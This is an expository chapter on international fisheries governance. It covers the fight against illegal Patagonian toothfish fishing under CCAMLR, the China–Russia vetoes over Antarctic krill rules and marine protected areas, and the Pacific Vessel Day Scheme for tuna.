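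The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) sets the catch limits. Its waters cover about 35 million square kilometres, most of them high seas. But many toothfish live around a few island groups, and a single coastal state controls fishing around each: France at Kerguelen and Crozet, Australia at Heard and McDonald Islands, and South Africa at the Prince Edward Islands.

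### The surge in illegal fishing

Soviet ships began large-scale longlining for toothfish near South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, in 1988/89, and the first illegal catches were made that season. Poachers arrived in the western Indian Ocean in large numbers in 1996. By 1997 licensed French and Australian crews were seeing them off Kerguelen and Heard Island, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *A history of the Patagonian toothfish fishery*. Denzil Miller, who was working for CCAMLR when he wrote *Patagonian Toothfish* (2004), reports more than 40 unlicensed vessels in South African waters in the 1997/98 season.

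CCAMLR estimates the illegal catch by multiplying the number of days poachers probably fished by the daily catch of licensed ships nearby (*Estimation of IUU catches of toothfish inside the Convention Area*, 2010). In one area in 2009/10, patrols and licensed crews sighted five poaching vessels. CCAMLR assumed that these vessels had fished for a total of 350 days and caught 2.6 tonnes a day, or 910 tonnes in all. The method misses ships that nobody sees, and Miller calls the results coarse.

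The table gives the estimates in tonnes, from CCAMLR's *Report of the Working Group on Fish Stock Assessment* (2010). The estimates include high-seas catches by ships from states outside CCAMLR, and those ships may not have broken any law that applied to them.

| Season | All CCAMLR waters | Kerguelen | Heard and McDonald | Prince Edward Islands (main area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995/96 | 16,666 | 833 | 3,000 | 4,958 |
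| 1996/97 | 32,673 | 6,094 | 7,117 | 7,327 |
| 1997/98 | 15,731 | 7,156 | 4,150 | 598 |
| 1998/99 | 6,743 | 1,237 | 427 | 173 |
| 1999/00 | 7,644 | 2,600 | 1,154 | 191 |
| 2000/01 | 8,802 | 4,550 | 2,004 | 120 |
| 2001/02 | 11,857 | 6,300 | 3,489 | 78 |
| 2002/03 | 7,422 | 5,518 | 1,274 | 120 |
| 2003/04 | 2,178 | 536 | 531 | 48 |
| 2006/07 | 4,700 | 451 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008/09 | 938 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2009/10 | 1,615 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

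*Global Cooperation among Diverse Organizations to Reduce Illegal Fishing in the Southern Ocean* (Österblom and Bodin, 2012) reports that at the peak, poachers took about four times the licensed quota, and their catch was worth over $150 million. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean* reports that 80,960 tonnes were caught illegally and 83,696 tonnes legally over a six-year period. In 2008/09, licensed ships caught 15,782 tonnes in CCAMLR's waters, nearly 17 times the estimated illegal catch.

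The later figures are uncertain too. CCAMLR first put the 2006/07 illegal catch at 3,615 tonnes, or 11% of total landings, according to the wildlife-trade monitoring group TRAFFIC. The 4,700 tonnes in the table come from a revision that used new estimates of poachers' gillnet catches.

### Vessel lists, catch documents and satellite tracking

CCAMLR first targeted the ships. Its *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world’s first catch document scheme* dates its formal blacklist to 1997. Members may not license a listed vessel or let their own ships exchange fish with it, and they must generally keep it out of port. But in 2004 Miller described the shared database of offending vessels as a recent addition, so the list may have had little force during the first fall in illegal catches.

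The second measure, in force since 7 May 2000, requires a catch document to accompany toothfish from the ship to the last country that imports it. When a ship lands its catch, a government official checks the weight, species and place of capture and issues or confirms the document. Each later export needs a document that refers back to that landing. If a ship lands 200 tonnes and a trader exports 120, traders can export at most 80 more from that landing. Members must refuse toothfish that arrives without these documents.

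ICCAT had tracked bluefin imports with a document since 1992. The toothfish scheme goes further by recording landings and covering fish caught outside CCAMLR's waters. Without that wider coverage, a skipper could poach off Kerguelen and claim the fish came from waters with no catch limit.

A captain can still lie about where he fished, so CCAMLR also requires satellite tracking on licensed ships. An official can compare the position on the catch document with the ship's recorded track. Tracking can't locate a poacher who carries no transmitter, but it makes it harder for a licensed ship to pass off his fish as its own.

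### Patrols and pursuits

France and Australia arrested 18 vessels around their islands between 1997 and 1999. Courts could seize a ship and its catch, and some fines exceeded $1 million.

The poachers responded by becoming better organised. Australia arrested the *Lena* and the *Volga* in 2002, and according to *Adapting to Regional Enforcement*, court records showed that the *Volga* had belonged to a fleet of at least seven boats. A tanker allegedly supplied them with fuel, and their crews received reports on the Australian patrol ship's position. The *Lena*'s master suggested that the owners had sacrificed the two oldest boats to save the more valuable ones.

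In 2003 an Australian patrol found the *Viarsa 1* near Heard Island and chased it for 7,200 kilometres. Ships from other CCAMLR members helped stop it about 4,000 kilometres southwest of Cape Town. An Australian jury later acquitted the crew members who stood trial, so catching a ship does not guarantee a conviction.

Private activists carried out the longest pursuit. In December 2014 the campaign group Sea Shepherd found the *Thunder*, a blacklisted ship, fishing with gillnets in Antarctic waters and followed it for 110 days. Nigeria removed the ship from its register during the chase. The *Thunder* sank off São Tomé and Príncipe in April 2015. The activists rescued the crew, but suspected that the captain had scuttled the ship to destroy evidence. A court in São Tomé convicted the captain and two engineers. Sea Shepherd had no power to arrest anyone, but by staying close it kept the ship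 from fishing or unloading unseen.

### Licensed firms and campaigners

Licensed fishing companies and environmental groups, which often oppose each other, both helped governments. The companies were losing fish and income to the poachers. The environmental groups feared for the stock and for albatrosses and other seabirds, which drown when they take bait from longlines. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Many interests one enemy* (2012) quotes Henrik Österblom, who studied the campaign, as saying that these threats gave the parties a reason to join forces.

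An activist at a small Norwegian organisation first raised money to find out who was behind the poaching. In 1997 the Tasmanian Conservation Trust set up a monitoring operation, ISOFISH, with money from licensed fishers and the Australian government. ISOFISH published information about the ships, owners and ports involved, including some information that diplomats could not easily have published. It closed in 1999. Licensed companies formed the Coalition of Legal Toothfish Operators (COLTO) in 2003 and continued the work.

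Their information reached governments through CCAMLR, where campaigners attend as observers and some national delegations include people from industry. When members knew who was poaching, they could press the flag state or the owner's home government to act. In the United States, prosecutors charged several South Africans over toothfish and rock lobster under a law against trade in illegally caught wildlife. The main defendants pleaded guilty and faced losing at least $5 million in assets. The prosecution reached the people who profited because they had sold their fish in a country with strong courts.

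### Which measure did the work?

Österblom and Carl Folke concluded in 2013 that illegal fishing had fallen to less than a tenth of its former level, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A southern comfort*. CCAMLR's estimates support this conclusion, since the 2009/10 figure is 5% of the peak. Österblom and Folke used interviews, surveys and a study of who worked with whom. Those methods can explain how the cooperation grew but can't separate the effects of individual measures. The dates and places in CCAMLR's figures are more useful for that.

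The catch document can't explain most of the first fall in illegal catch, because the estimated catch dropped by 79% between 1996/97 and 1998/99, before the document existed. Miller cites a suggestion that poachers held back in 1998/99 because they expected the document, but members only began work on trade measures in 1998, and the catch more than halved that season.

Overfishing caused some of the early fall in the illegal catch. Around the Prince Edward Islands the illegal catch fell by 92% in a single season, although South Africa had few means of patrolling there. According to *Adapting to Regional Enforcement*, the ships left South African waters because the stock was depleted, and left French, Australian and British waters because surveillance had improved.

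Kerguelen is a better test of enforcement. The illegal catch there rose for two seasons after the document took effect, reaching 6,300 tonnes in 2001/02. It then fell from 5,518 tonnes in 2002/03 to 536 tonnes in 2003/04. Licensed ships landed 5,238 tonnes from the same area in 2008/09, so the stock had not become too poor to fish. By the time the illegal catch fell, France, Australia and South Africa were cooperating more closely, and Australia had announced armed patrols. The greater risk of arrest seems the most likely cause, though the document may have helped by reducing what poachers earned.

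Miller reports that fish without papers sold for at least 20% less. The average landing by suspected poachers in the late 1990s was 208 tonnes, worth about $1 million at the mid-1990s price of $5 a kilogram. A 20% discount would have cost the owner $208,000 per landing, slightly more than the $200,000 expected cost of a 10% chance of losing a $2 million ship. Together, the two costs could turn a profitable trip into a loss. But the price has since risen to around $30 a kilogram, so even with the same discount, a poacher today would receive almost $5 million for a landing of the same size.

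Patrols also pushed some illegal fishing elsewhere. In 2009/10, Antarctic toothfish, a related species that lives farther south, made up 92% of the estimated illegal catch. Much of that catch came from the high seas, where no coastal state could arrest the ships, so CCAMLR depended on closing markets and ports. COLTO reports that INTERPOL later issued notices for the few remaining ships, and that all of them have been arrested or sunk. It estimates the illegal catch since 2016 at less than 250 tonnes a year. COLTO is an industry group with an interest in declaring success, and CCAMLR has published no official estimate since 2011 to compare with this figure.

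### The Port State Measures Agreement

CCAMLR could close its own members' ports, but a poacher could sail to another. In 2009 states adopted the Agreement on Port State Measures, which entered into force in 2016, as FAO's *International Day for the fight against IUU fishing* records. It applies to foreign fishing vessels and to the ships that carry their catch, and it works in five steps:

1. **Advance notice.** The ship asks for permission before it arrives. It reports its identity, its fishing licences, the fish on board and any transfers from other vessels.
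2. **Entry decision.** The port state checks this information, for instance against blacklists. If it has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, it must refuse entry or admit the ship only for inspection and enforcement.
3. **Inspection.** Officials examine the papers, gear and holds of enough ships to meet the agreement's purpose. Ships that another port has turned away come first.
4. **Refusal of services.** If a ship lacks a valid licence, or there are good grounds to suspect illegal fishing, the port state must stop it from landing fish, refuelling or getting repairs. Help that the crew needs for health or safety is exempt.
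5. **Notice to others.** The port state reports its findings to the flag state and, where appropriate, to the coastal states and fisheries organisations concerned. The flag state must investigate if there are clear grounds to believe that the ship fished illegally.

Under this system a port state can refuse a landing without proving a crime or asking the flag state's permission, because foreign ships have no general right to sell fish in its harbours. This avoids the legal risk Canada took when it seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas. Refusal can also cost an owner more than a fine, since the catch stays unsold while the ship keeps burning fuel.

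By 2025 the agreement had about 80 parties, counting the European Union as one. China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet, joined only that year.

### How ships avoid the controls

Owners of boats poaching toothfish had already responded to port closures by landing their catch elsewhere. From 1995 to 1999, 69% of the port records for suspected illegal toothfish came from Port Louis in Mauritius and 23% from Walvis Bay in Namibia. Both ports eventually stopped the trade. In the next five years, suspected landings appeared for the first time in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore.

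Shipowners can often afford a longer voyage to a port with lax controls. If the detour adds 12 days at sea and each day costs $10,000, the owner of a $1 million catch loses 12% of its value. The detour becomes unprofitable only when the remaining lax ports are very far away or few enough to demand high fees. Each new party to the agreement therefore makes it more effective for the others, and also brings more business to the ports that stay outside.

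Some ships may avoid landing their catch at all. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* found only one recorded landing of suspected illegal toothfish from 2005 to 2009, although known poaching vessels visited ports 28 more times in that period. Many listed ships arrived with empty holds, and investigators suspected that their crews had passed the fish at sea to cargo ships or licensed boats. The port agreement covers the ship that receives the fish, but an inspector who sees only the cargo ship has to trust its papers about where the fish came from. Observers on Pacific tuna vessels face a similar problem.

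The agreement has a legal gap for domestic vessels. A port state applies it to foreign ships and promises only that controls on its own fleet will be at least as effective, which other governments are not well placed to check. A Spanish-owned tuna vessel flagged to Seychelles counts as domestic when it lands its catch there, so changing flag can also take a vessel out of the agreement's inspections.

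Port officials can also be too few or too easy to bribe, and one toothfish trial exposed payments to them. A harbour in a poor country may earn more from foreign ships than the government would gain by turning them away. Miller argued in 2004 that developing countries involved in the trade needed some other income to make turning ships away worthwhile.

Nobody has good evidence of how much the agreement has reduced illegal fishing worldwide. FAO states that illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing accounts for about a fifth of the world's catch, but that average is too broad to show what changed after 2016. A count of refused ships is not much more useful. Refusals could rise because inspectors are working harder or because more poachers are trying to use the port, and a strict port may have few refusals because poachers stay away.

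### The European Union's warnings and import bans

The EU, one of the largest importers of seafood, had already begun using access to its market to combat illegal fishing more broadly. Since January 2010, it has required imports of wild-caught fish to have a certificate in which the flag state confirms that the catch was legal. If a country does too little against illegal fishing, the European Commission can issue a formal warning, known as a yellow card, which is followed by talks on reforms. If the talks fail, the EU can issue a red card, which bans imports of fish caught by that country's vessels.

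The toothfish document covers only toothfish, whereas an EU ban covers a country's whole fleet, including boats that obeyed the law. The ban penalizes legal exporters, but it also gives them a strong reason to press their government for reform.

The EU issued its first eight warnings in November 2012, to countries including Belize, Panama and Togo, whose flags toothfish poachers had used. In 2014 it banned fish from Belize, Cambodia and Guinea. Belize changed its rules and regained access within a year, but Cambodia was still under the ban a decade later. Thailand, a much larger exporter, received a warning in 2015, rewrote its fisheries law, expanded its tracking and port inspections, and got the warning lifted in 2019. The threat of a ban seems to work best on countries that sell a lot of fish to Europe and have officials who can carry out reforms. A lifted warning is evidence that a country's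 laws and controls have improved, but not necessarily that illegal catches have fallen.

Critics say the EU treats countries unequally. By 2025 it had warned more than 25 countries and territories but never China, despite many reports of illegal fishing by Chinese vessels. The EU doesn't warn only small states, since Thailand, South Korea and Taiwan all received warnings. But a ban on Chinese fish would hurt European processors and could lead China to retaliate, and these risks probably played some part.

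For years the certificates were also mostly on paper, with no shared EU database, so a trader could try to use copies of one certificate to import different shipments through different countries. The EU did not make an electronic system compulsory for importers until 2026.

### Why toothfish was easier to control than most fish

Toothfish had few large buyers. Miller estimated that the countries using the catch document accounted for more than 90% of the world trade, and the United States and Japan were among the most important markets. When those two refused a shipment, the seller had few good alternatives. By contrast, fish eaten where it is landed never passes through customs, where officials could check its documents.

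The high price of toothfish attracted poachers, but it also helped the controls work. Licensed firms could afford trackers and paperwork, and the fishery was valuable enough for coastal states to pay for a patrol ship. For a cheap fish, the same controls could cost more than the catch was worth.

Officials could also usually identify toothfish. Some traders hid it among shipments of bass, and customs codes did not always separate the two, but inspectors had a single valuable product to watch for. Fishmeal made from several species would be much harder to trace to a ship.

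Legal operators gained directly when the poachers left. Few companies held licences, so each could expect a sizeable share of the recovered catch and was willing to pay for investigations and pass on what it knew. The coastal states that overfish Northeast Atlantic mackerel have no similar way to shut one another out.

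## Antarctic krill and marine protected areas

CCAMLR could act against toothfish poachers partly because licensed fleets gained when the poachers left. Closing waters to those fleets has been much harder. Any of CCAMLR's 27 members can block a decision, and since 2016 China and Russia have refused every proposed marine protected area. In 2024 they also refused to renew a rule that spread out the catch of krill, thumb-sized crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat.

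### How CCAMLR decides

Article II of CCAMLR's *Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources*, adopted in 1980, makes conservation the objective and says that conservation "includes rational use". Members may therefore fish under three conditions. They must keep a stock near or above the size at which it grows most in a year (half the carrying capacity in the Gordon-Schaefer model), preserve the ecological links between the species they catch and the animals that depend on them, and avoid changes that could not be reversed within two or three decades. The second condition matters most for krill, because a catch that is small relative to the whole krill stock can still leave too little food near a penguin colony.

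A new measure starts with the Scientific Committee, on which every member has a seat. The commission must take "full account" of the committee's advice and use the best scientific evidence available, but it need not follow the advice. It decides matters of substance by consensus, which in practice means that no member formally objects, and everything else by simple majority. Deciding whether a question is one of substance also requires consensus, so a majority can't get around a veto by calling the question procedural. Members also have 90 days to opt out of a measure after its adoption, much as NAFO's members could, though a member that dislikes a measure can block it before then.

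### What consensus bought

CCAMLR took its consensus rule from the Antarctic Treaty, some of whose parties claim parts of Antarctica while others recognise no claims. A voting majority could have made rules for waters that a claimant considers its own, or bound states that reject the claim to rules that seemed to confirm it. Consensus removed both risks. It also let the Soviet Union and other states with fishing fleets join without fear of being voted out of the fishery.

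CCAMLR has also produced many measures. *Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR* (Goldsworthy, 2022) tracked the proposals that members submitted from 1982 to 2019. Members adopted most of them after amendment, usually within two annual meetings. Proposals about fisheries management and compliance were the most successful, while no proposal specifically about climate change succeeded.

Members could take a long time to agree even on fishing rules. In 1998 they first discussed putting scientific observers on all krill vessels. Japan and South Korea, and later China, objected that the catch was too small to justify the cost. Supporters settled for a target of 50% coverage by 2010. In 2016, 18 years after the first discussion, all members agreed to reach 100% by 2021, and the rule applied to every krill fleet.

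The consensus rule also lets a member protect its own ships. In 2020 a New Zealand patrol aircraft saw the Russian vessel *Palmer* apparently fishing in a closed area, about 800 nautical miles from its reported position. New Zealand proposed blacklisting the ship, but Russia disputed the evidence and blocked the listing. Members other than China and Russia block proposals too. Argentina held up an EU plan for trade measures against illegal fishing for years, arguing that CCAMLR had no authority over states outside it, and four other members eventually agreed with Argentina.

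An objection at NAFO freed only the objector, but a single refusal at CCAMLR leaves all the members without a rule.

### From the South Orkneys to the Ross Sea

In 2009 CCAMLR created its first marine protected area, south of the South Orkney Islands, and promised a representative network around Antarctica. The deadline for the network was 2012, according to La Jornada Net's *Llaman a los líderes a superar el estancamiento de la última década*. In 2011 all members, including China and Russia, adopted a general framework for creating such areas.

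The United States and New Zealand each proposed a protected area in the Ross Sea, and they merged their plans in 2012. In 2014, China and Russia were still blocking the merged plan and another for East Antarctica. The Taipei Times (2014) reported that objections in 2013 were about the size of the areas.

The sponsors revised the Ross Sea plan every year. According to Goldsworthy, they met China's concerns by adding a zone for exploratory krill fishing, allowing krill fishing in the zone for toothfish research and setting an expiry date. Russia agreed after these changes and intense diplomacy, which personally involved US Secretary of State John Kerry. CCAMLR adopted the area in 2016. It covers 1.55 million square kilometres, a large part of it closed to commercial fishing, and expires after 35 years unless every member agrees to renew it.

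China and Russia did not accept the other proposed protected areas, even though the sponsors also offered fishing zones and accepted expiry dates. Four of these proposals were open before the 2026 meeting: one for East Antarctica, two for parts of the Weddell Sea and one for the Antarctic Peninsula. The Ritz Herald's *ASOC Calls on CCAMLR to Adopt Antarctic Peninsula MPA* reports that these four areas and the two existing ones would together cover about 26% of the Southern Ocean.

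China and Russia have accepted more modest protection in the form of temporary areas reserved for scientific study. In 2011 the EU proposed protecting waters exposed when an ice shelf collapses, but withdrew the plan after China and Russia opposed it. It proposed the temporary areas in 2015, and all members accepted them a year later. Even these areas need renewal, and China and Russia have since blocked an extension of the one at Pine Island Glacier.

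### What China and Russia object to

China and Russia both appear to regard CCAMLR as a fisheries body that may close small areas for a season but should not set aside vast ones for biodiversity. They can cite the phrase "rational use" in the convention. But Article IX also lets the commission close areas "for purposes of scientific study or conservation", so the convention permits large protected areas, though it doesn't require them.

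Russia and China also want more evidence. In 2016 the Scientific Committee agreed that the Weddell Sea proposal rested on the best science available. Russia, which had welcomed the project three years earlier, replied that members should first define what makes a protected area effective and how to measure its success. By 2023 it wanted to suspend all talks on new areas until members had rewritten the framework. That year China complained that the two existing areas were "not demonstrably contributing" to dealing with climate change, as Daily Maverick's *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026) recounts. Most members answered that precaution requires them to act despite gaps in knowledge and that Russia's demands would set "unachievable barriers".

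The request for measurable goals is reasonable, since without them nobody can tell whether a closure works. China's complaint about climate change is weaker. A fishing ban can't stop the water from warming, but its supporters mainly claim that it removes one pressure on animals and gives scientists an unfished area for comparison. It is also hard to justify demanding years of surveys before closing an area while accepting far less evidence for fishing it.

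China's and Russia's motives are harder to establish than their arguments. Goldsworthy links China's refusals most strongly to its present and planned fishing. She notes that Russia lost some of its own fishing to the Ross Sea protected area, and that it seems willing to give its consent in exchange for permission to keep its ships fishing. In 2022 the US government called Russia's repeated rejection of scientific findings an abuse of its commitment to consensus, according to The Independent. The war in Ukraine has made compromise with Russia harder still, and members now open each meeting by condemning the invasion.

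In CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-third meeting of the Commission* (2024), China's delegation declares a commitment to "understanding, protecting and utilising Antarctica" and calls protected areas one conservation tool among several. Nengye Liu, a law professor in Singapore, told Daily Maverick that China's government sees a protected area as a last resort that should be seasonal and limited in time. If he is right, China's refusals reflect a fairly stable view of what Antarctica is for, and better surveys alone won't change them.

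### The limit on krill

Krill fishing is concentrated in the southwest Atlantic, around the Antarctic Peninsula and the islands to its north and east. The stock there is about 60 million tonnes, according to surveys. CCAMLR's formal limit for the area is 5.61 million tonnes a season, but fleets must stop at a trigger level of 620,000 tonnes, about 1% of the stock, until members agree on how to spread a larger catch across these waters.

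In 2009 members added Conservation Measure 51-07, which divided the 620,000 tonnes among four subareas so that boats could not take all of it in one place. They made it temporary because they intended to replace it with something better. The Pew Bertarelli Ocean Legacy Project's *Timeline for Krill Conservation Measures Confirmed* (2023) reports that members renewed the measure that year and decided to develop new krill rules and the Peninsula protected area together.

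In July 2024 delegates met in South Korea to prepare the combined deal, which would have allowed a larger krill catch and created the protected area. Many left believing that the main countries had reached an understanding. The deal collapsed in the last two days of the October meeting in Hobart, according to Dialogue Earth's *Fishing rows leave Antarctic protections dead in the water*. South China Morning Post's *Antarctica’s krill catch hits record high* (2025) attributes the failure to China's objections to persistent Western demands. China and Russia then blocked the renewal of Measure 51-07. Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy (2024) point out in *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* that the fleets could now take all 620,000 tonnes in one place.

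The effect showed within the first seven months of the next season, when boats caught 518,568 tonnes and took nearly 60% more in one hot spot than in the whole previous season (Saving Seafood). The fishery reached the trigger level for the first time on 1 August 2025 and closed about four months early. In 2026 it closed on 12 August. Krill boats now race for a shared limit, as halibut boats once did, and the vessels get larger every year. China added a fifth super trawler in 2025, and Norway's Aker BioMarine planned a new ship for 2026, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025).

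### Is the fishing doing harm?

The concern about krill fishing is where and when the boats fish. Penguins breed roughly from November to March and can't travel far from their chicks, so a trawler that empties a nearby swarm may affect them even if krill is plentiful elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the fleets are depleting krill as a whole. *Antarctic krill fishing* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that large surveys in 2000 and 2019 found a fairly stable stock. The fishery also stopped at its limit in both years.

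Counts of fur seal pups at the two main colonies in the South Shetland Islands fell by up to 90% between 2008 and 2023. Tina Schoolmeester, who led a 2026 report on krill management, warns that fishing alone can't explain this, because sea ice has shrunk and the water has warmed over the same period. Most of the decline also came before Measure 51-07 lapsed, so it is poor evidence of the lapse's effects. CCAMLR's Scientific Committee still called the new concentration of fishing "not precautionary", according to The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Krill Fishery Shuts Early for Second Straight Year* (2026). Precaution seems the right test, since the convention asks members to limit the risk of lasting damage without waiting for proof.

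### Why an expiry date shifts power

Under consensus, a permanent rule stays in force until every member agrees to drop it. If the rule has an expiry date, any member that opposes it can end it by blocking its renewal.

An invented example shows how this affects bargaining. The numbers stand for how much each outcome is worth to a fishing state and to a state that cares mainly about conservation.

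| Outcome | Fishing state | Conservation state |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on where boats fish | 10 | 0 |
| Existing rule continues | 6 | 6 |
| Package of a protected area and a higher catch | 8 | 9 |

If the existing rule is permanent, failed talks leave each state with 6. Both do better with the package, so they have reason to sign it. If the rule instead expires when talks fail, and nothing else changes, the fishing state gets 10 by refusing, so it turns down the same package. The conservation state would have to offer it terms worth more than 10.

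The two main rules on krill fishing make a useful comparison because only one had an expiry date. The subarea limits had to be renewed, so China and Russia could end them by refusing. The 620,000-tonne trigger level does not expire, so states that want a higher catch need everyone's consent. Norway asked for 1.2 million tonnes in 2025 and failed, according to Daily Maverick's *The krill crisis* (2026).

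Supporters of a rule often accept an expiry date because they couldn't get the rule otherwise. Fifteen years of spread-out fishing were probably better than none, and a deadline can push members to update a rule as the science improves. But supporters could have asked for Measure 51-07 to stay in force until members adopted a replacement. The Ross Sea protected area could also lapse, though later, since one member could end it in the early 2050s by withholding its consent.

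### The October 2026 meeting

CCAMLR's members had another package to consider when they met in Hobart from 19 to 30 October 2026. The Peninsula proposal, from Argentina and Chile, covered 456,000 square kilometres. It would have banned krill fishing in the coastal waters where breeding animals feed and closed a separate zone for part of the year. Conservation groups wanted it paired with new krill rules that would divide the catch among smaller areas and between summer and winter, and let the catch rise gradually.

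China and Russia blocked the protected area again. Norway's proposal for a higher krill catch also failed, and members did not agree on a new way to spread out the fishing (UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on new marine protected areas*). Many members agreed to continue talks about the Peninsula before the next meeting, according to The Ritz Herald.

China introduced a proposal for a protected area of 127,000 square kilometres off East Antarctica, in what it calls the Cosmonauts Sea. The area would be about an eighth of the size of the East Antarctic one that other members want, and its protection would expire after 20 years unless all members agreed to renew or replace it. Campaigners object that nobody catches krill in the waters it would close to krill fishing. That alone is a weak objection, because a closure is easiest to agree on before a fleet depends on the area. The expiry date is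 a bigger flaw, since the protection could end just as boats began to arrive.

China also proposed rewriting the 2011 framework. Its draft would delete some conservation objectives, including climate resilience, and require "multi-year" ocean surveys without specifying how many years. Members would have to revise the pending proposals to fit the new rules before considering them for adoption, which could delay the four older proposals by many more years. Still, China can hardly argue that CCAMLR shouldn't create any protected areas when it has proposed one itself. Members discussed both Chinese proposals without deciding on either.

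### Ways around the veto

Majority voting would stop a single member from blocking a protected area, but members can't introduce it through their rules of procedure, because the convention itself requires consensus. The states that use the veto would have to agree to give it up. Even then, an outvoted member could still opt out within 90 days. If China opted out, the area would not bind the fleet that took 37% of the krill catch in 2025. It would still restrict the other fleets, and China would have to defend its exemption openly.

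A smaller reform would keep the veto but make it harder to use. Goldsworthy found that CCAMLR has no procedure for cases in which one or two members can't accept a proposal, and that some members wait for the sponsors to solve their problems with it. Members could require a state that blocks a proposal to give scientific reasons and offer an alternative, much as the South Pacific organisation does with objections. This requirement would not persuade a government determined to refuse, and adopting it would also need consensus.

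Package deals have the best record, because one produced the Ross Sea protected area. The early closures should also make a deal more attractive to the krill fleets than it was in 2024. In the example above, if losing four months of fishing reduces the value of having no rule from 10 to 7, the fishing state would accept the package, which is worth 8 to it. But two more meetings have failed since the first closure, so either the fleets lose less from the closures than this or krill is not the only obstacle. Russia is harder to persuade. Norway, China and South Korea took about 92% of the krill catch in the decade to 2024, so a higher limit offers Russia little. It followed China in 2016 and might do so again, though its relations with the other members are far worse now.

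Linking the two issues also gives each side something to hold back. In 2025 a few members tried to separate the krill rules from the protected area, according to Marine Technology News' *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (2025). Conservation-minded states resisted, because a higher catch limit is the main thing they have to offer. The drawback is that the fishing stays concentrated in the meantime. HeadTopics' *Stallo CCAMLR Hobart* reports that the director of the industry's association expects measures by 2027. But Aker BioMarine also believed that agreement was close after the 2025 meeting, according to its *CCAMLR 2025 a foundation built for Antarctic protection* (2025).

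Many krill companies voluntarily keep their boats away from penguin colonies in summer, but generally for only three or four months, and scientists don't know whether that is enough. A company that leaves a rich area alone may also lose the catch to a rival before the fishery closes, and new companies are free to ignore the arrangement. Voluntary closures are worth having while governments negotiate, but they are a poor substitute for a rule that covers every boat.

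Some campaigners look to the High Seas Treaty, a 2023 UN agreement on protecting life in international waters. Its parties can create protected areas by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus. But the treaty requires them not to undermine existing bodies such as CCAMLR, and it binds only the states that join. In CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025), South Korea urges members to start working out how the treaty and CCAMLR will fit together. For now the treaty seems more useful as a source of pressure, because if its parties begin protecting other parts of the high seas, CCAMLR's members will find it harder to explain why they can't do the same around Antarctica.

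## The Vessel Day Scheme for Pacific tuna

In the tropical western Pacific, most skipjack, the small tuna that fills most cans, swim through the zones of island states that can turn fishing boats away, whereas the krill fleets off the Antarctic Peninsula pay no coastal state for their catch. From 2007, eight of the island states, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), introduced a joint system for selling purse seiners access by the day. They are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Tokelau, a New Zealand territory of about 1,500 people, took part from 2012 until February 2026.

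PNA's members own the waters, but foreign companies do much of the fishing. The members' agreement limits how many fishing days they sell and sets a minimum price. This makes it more like a cartel of oil producers than a treaty between states that share mackerel or cod, which bargain mainly over how much their own boats may take. The journalist Giff Johnson calls the group a "tuna cartel".

### Why island states undercut one another

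An invented example shows what the islands gain by selling together. Two states sell fishing days in their waters, and together they offer more days than the fleet wants. Each day earns a boat $20,000 after fuel and wages. If one state asks $8,000 a day, the other can take its customers by asking $7,900, and the first then has to go lower still. An unsold day earns nothing, so a state with days left over gains by accepting almost any price. The boats end up keeping nearly all of the $20,000.

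If the two states offer fewer days than the fleet wants, the companies have to compete for them instead. In RNZ's *PNA countries reap licencing revenue*, Transform Aqorau, the first head of PNA's office, credited this scarcity for the high revenue.

Members again face a prisoner's dilemma, because each can gain by cheating on price instead of catch. Suppose one has 1,000 unsold days and sells them for $6,000 each when the others charge $8,000. It earns $6 million, but if the others then have to match its price on 30,000 days, they lose $60 million.

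The members' strongest protection is that boats have few equally good places to fish. Three outside consultants who reviewed the scheme for PNA in 2014 estimated that the members' zones, with the pockets of high seas between them, supplied about 60% of the region's tuna and close to 80% of what purse seiners caught. Another 25% of the region's tuna came from the waters of Indonesia, the Philippines and Japan, which those countries mostly fished themselves. The consultants still warned that higher fees would push some boats into waters outside the scheme, and advised the members to bring more of those waters into it.

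### How the members divide and count days

PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) sets out the rules. Each year the members set a total allowable effort, the maximum number of days that purse seiners may fish across all the members' zones in the next calendar year. They then divide it into national allocations.

The formula for the allocations is confidential. In 2014, according to the consultants, it gave 60% weight to recent fishing in a member's waters and 40% to the share of the tuna found there. A member with 10% of the fishing and 20% of the tuna would therefore receive

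0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

If the member's share of the fishing rose to 15%, its allocation would rise to 17%. With a total of 44,033 days, that is 1,321 extra days, worth $10.6 million a year at $8,000 each. The consultants objected that this rewards a member for selling days cheaply, since every day fished in its waters strengthens its later claim. It also discourages a member from passing days to a neighbour with better fishing. They recommended shares that the members would review only every five or ten years.

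A day counts as a fishing day if a licensed purse seiner is in a member's zone outside port, unless the operator shows that the vessel didn't fish. Accepted reasons include storms, breakdowns and sailing to port with a full hold. Putting out or collecting floating fish aggregating devices is also accepted, although this work helps the crew catch more later. Time in archipelagic waters, which lie among a country's islands, doesn't count either.

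If a boat crosses a boundary, the members split the day by the hours it spent in each zone. They also adjust for the vessel's length. A vessel under 50 metres uses half a day for each day it fishes, one between 50 and 80 metres uses a full day, and one over 80 metres uses a day and a half. The consultants heard that companies were building boats just short of 80 metres.

Members can't carry unused days into the next year. A member that exceeds its allocation by fewer than 100 days loses that many days from the next year's allocation. For a larger excess, it loses 120% of the excess, so a member that goes over by 500 days loses 600.

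A boat must also be on PNA's vessel register. PNA's office can remove a boat that breaks the rules, but only if no member objects. A registered boat must transmit its position at least every hour. If the transmitter fails, the crew must report by other means every four hours, or stow the gear and go to port. These duties are a condition of access to the waters, so an owner can't escape them by changing flags.

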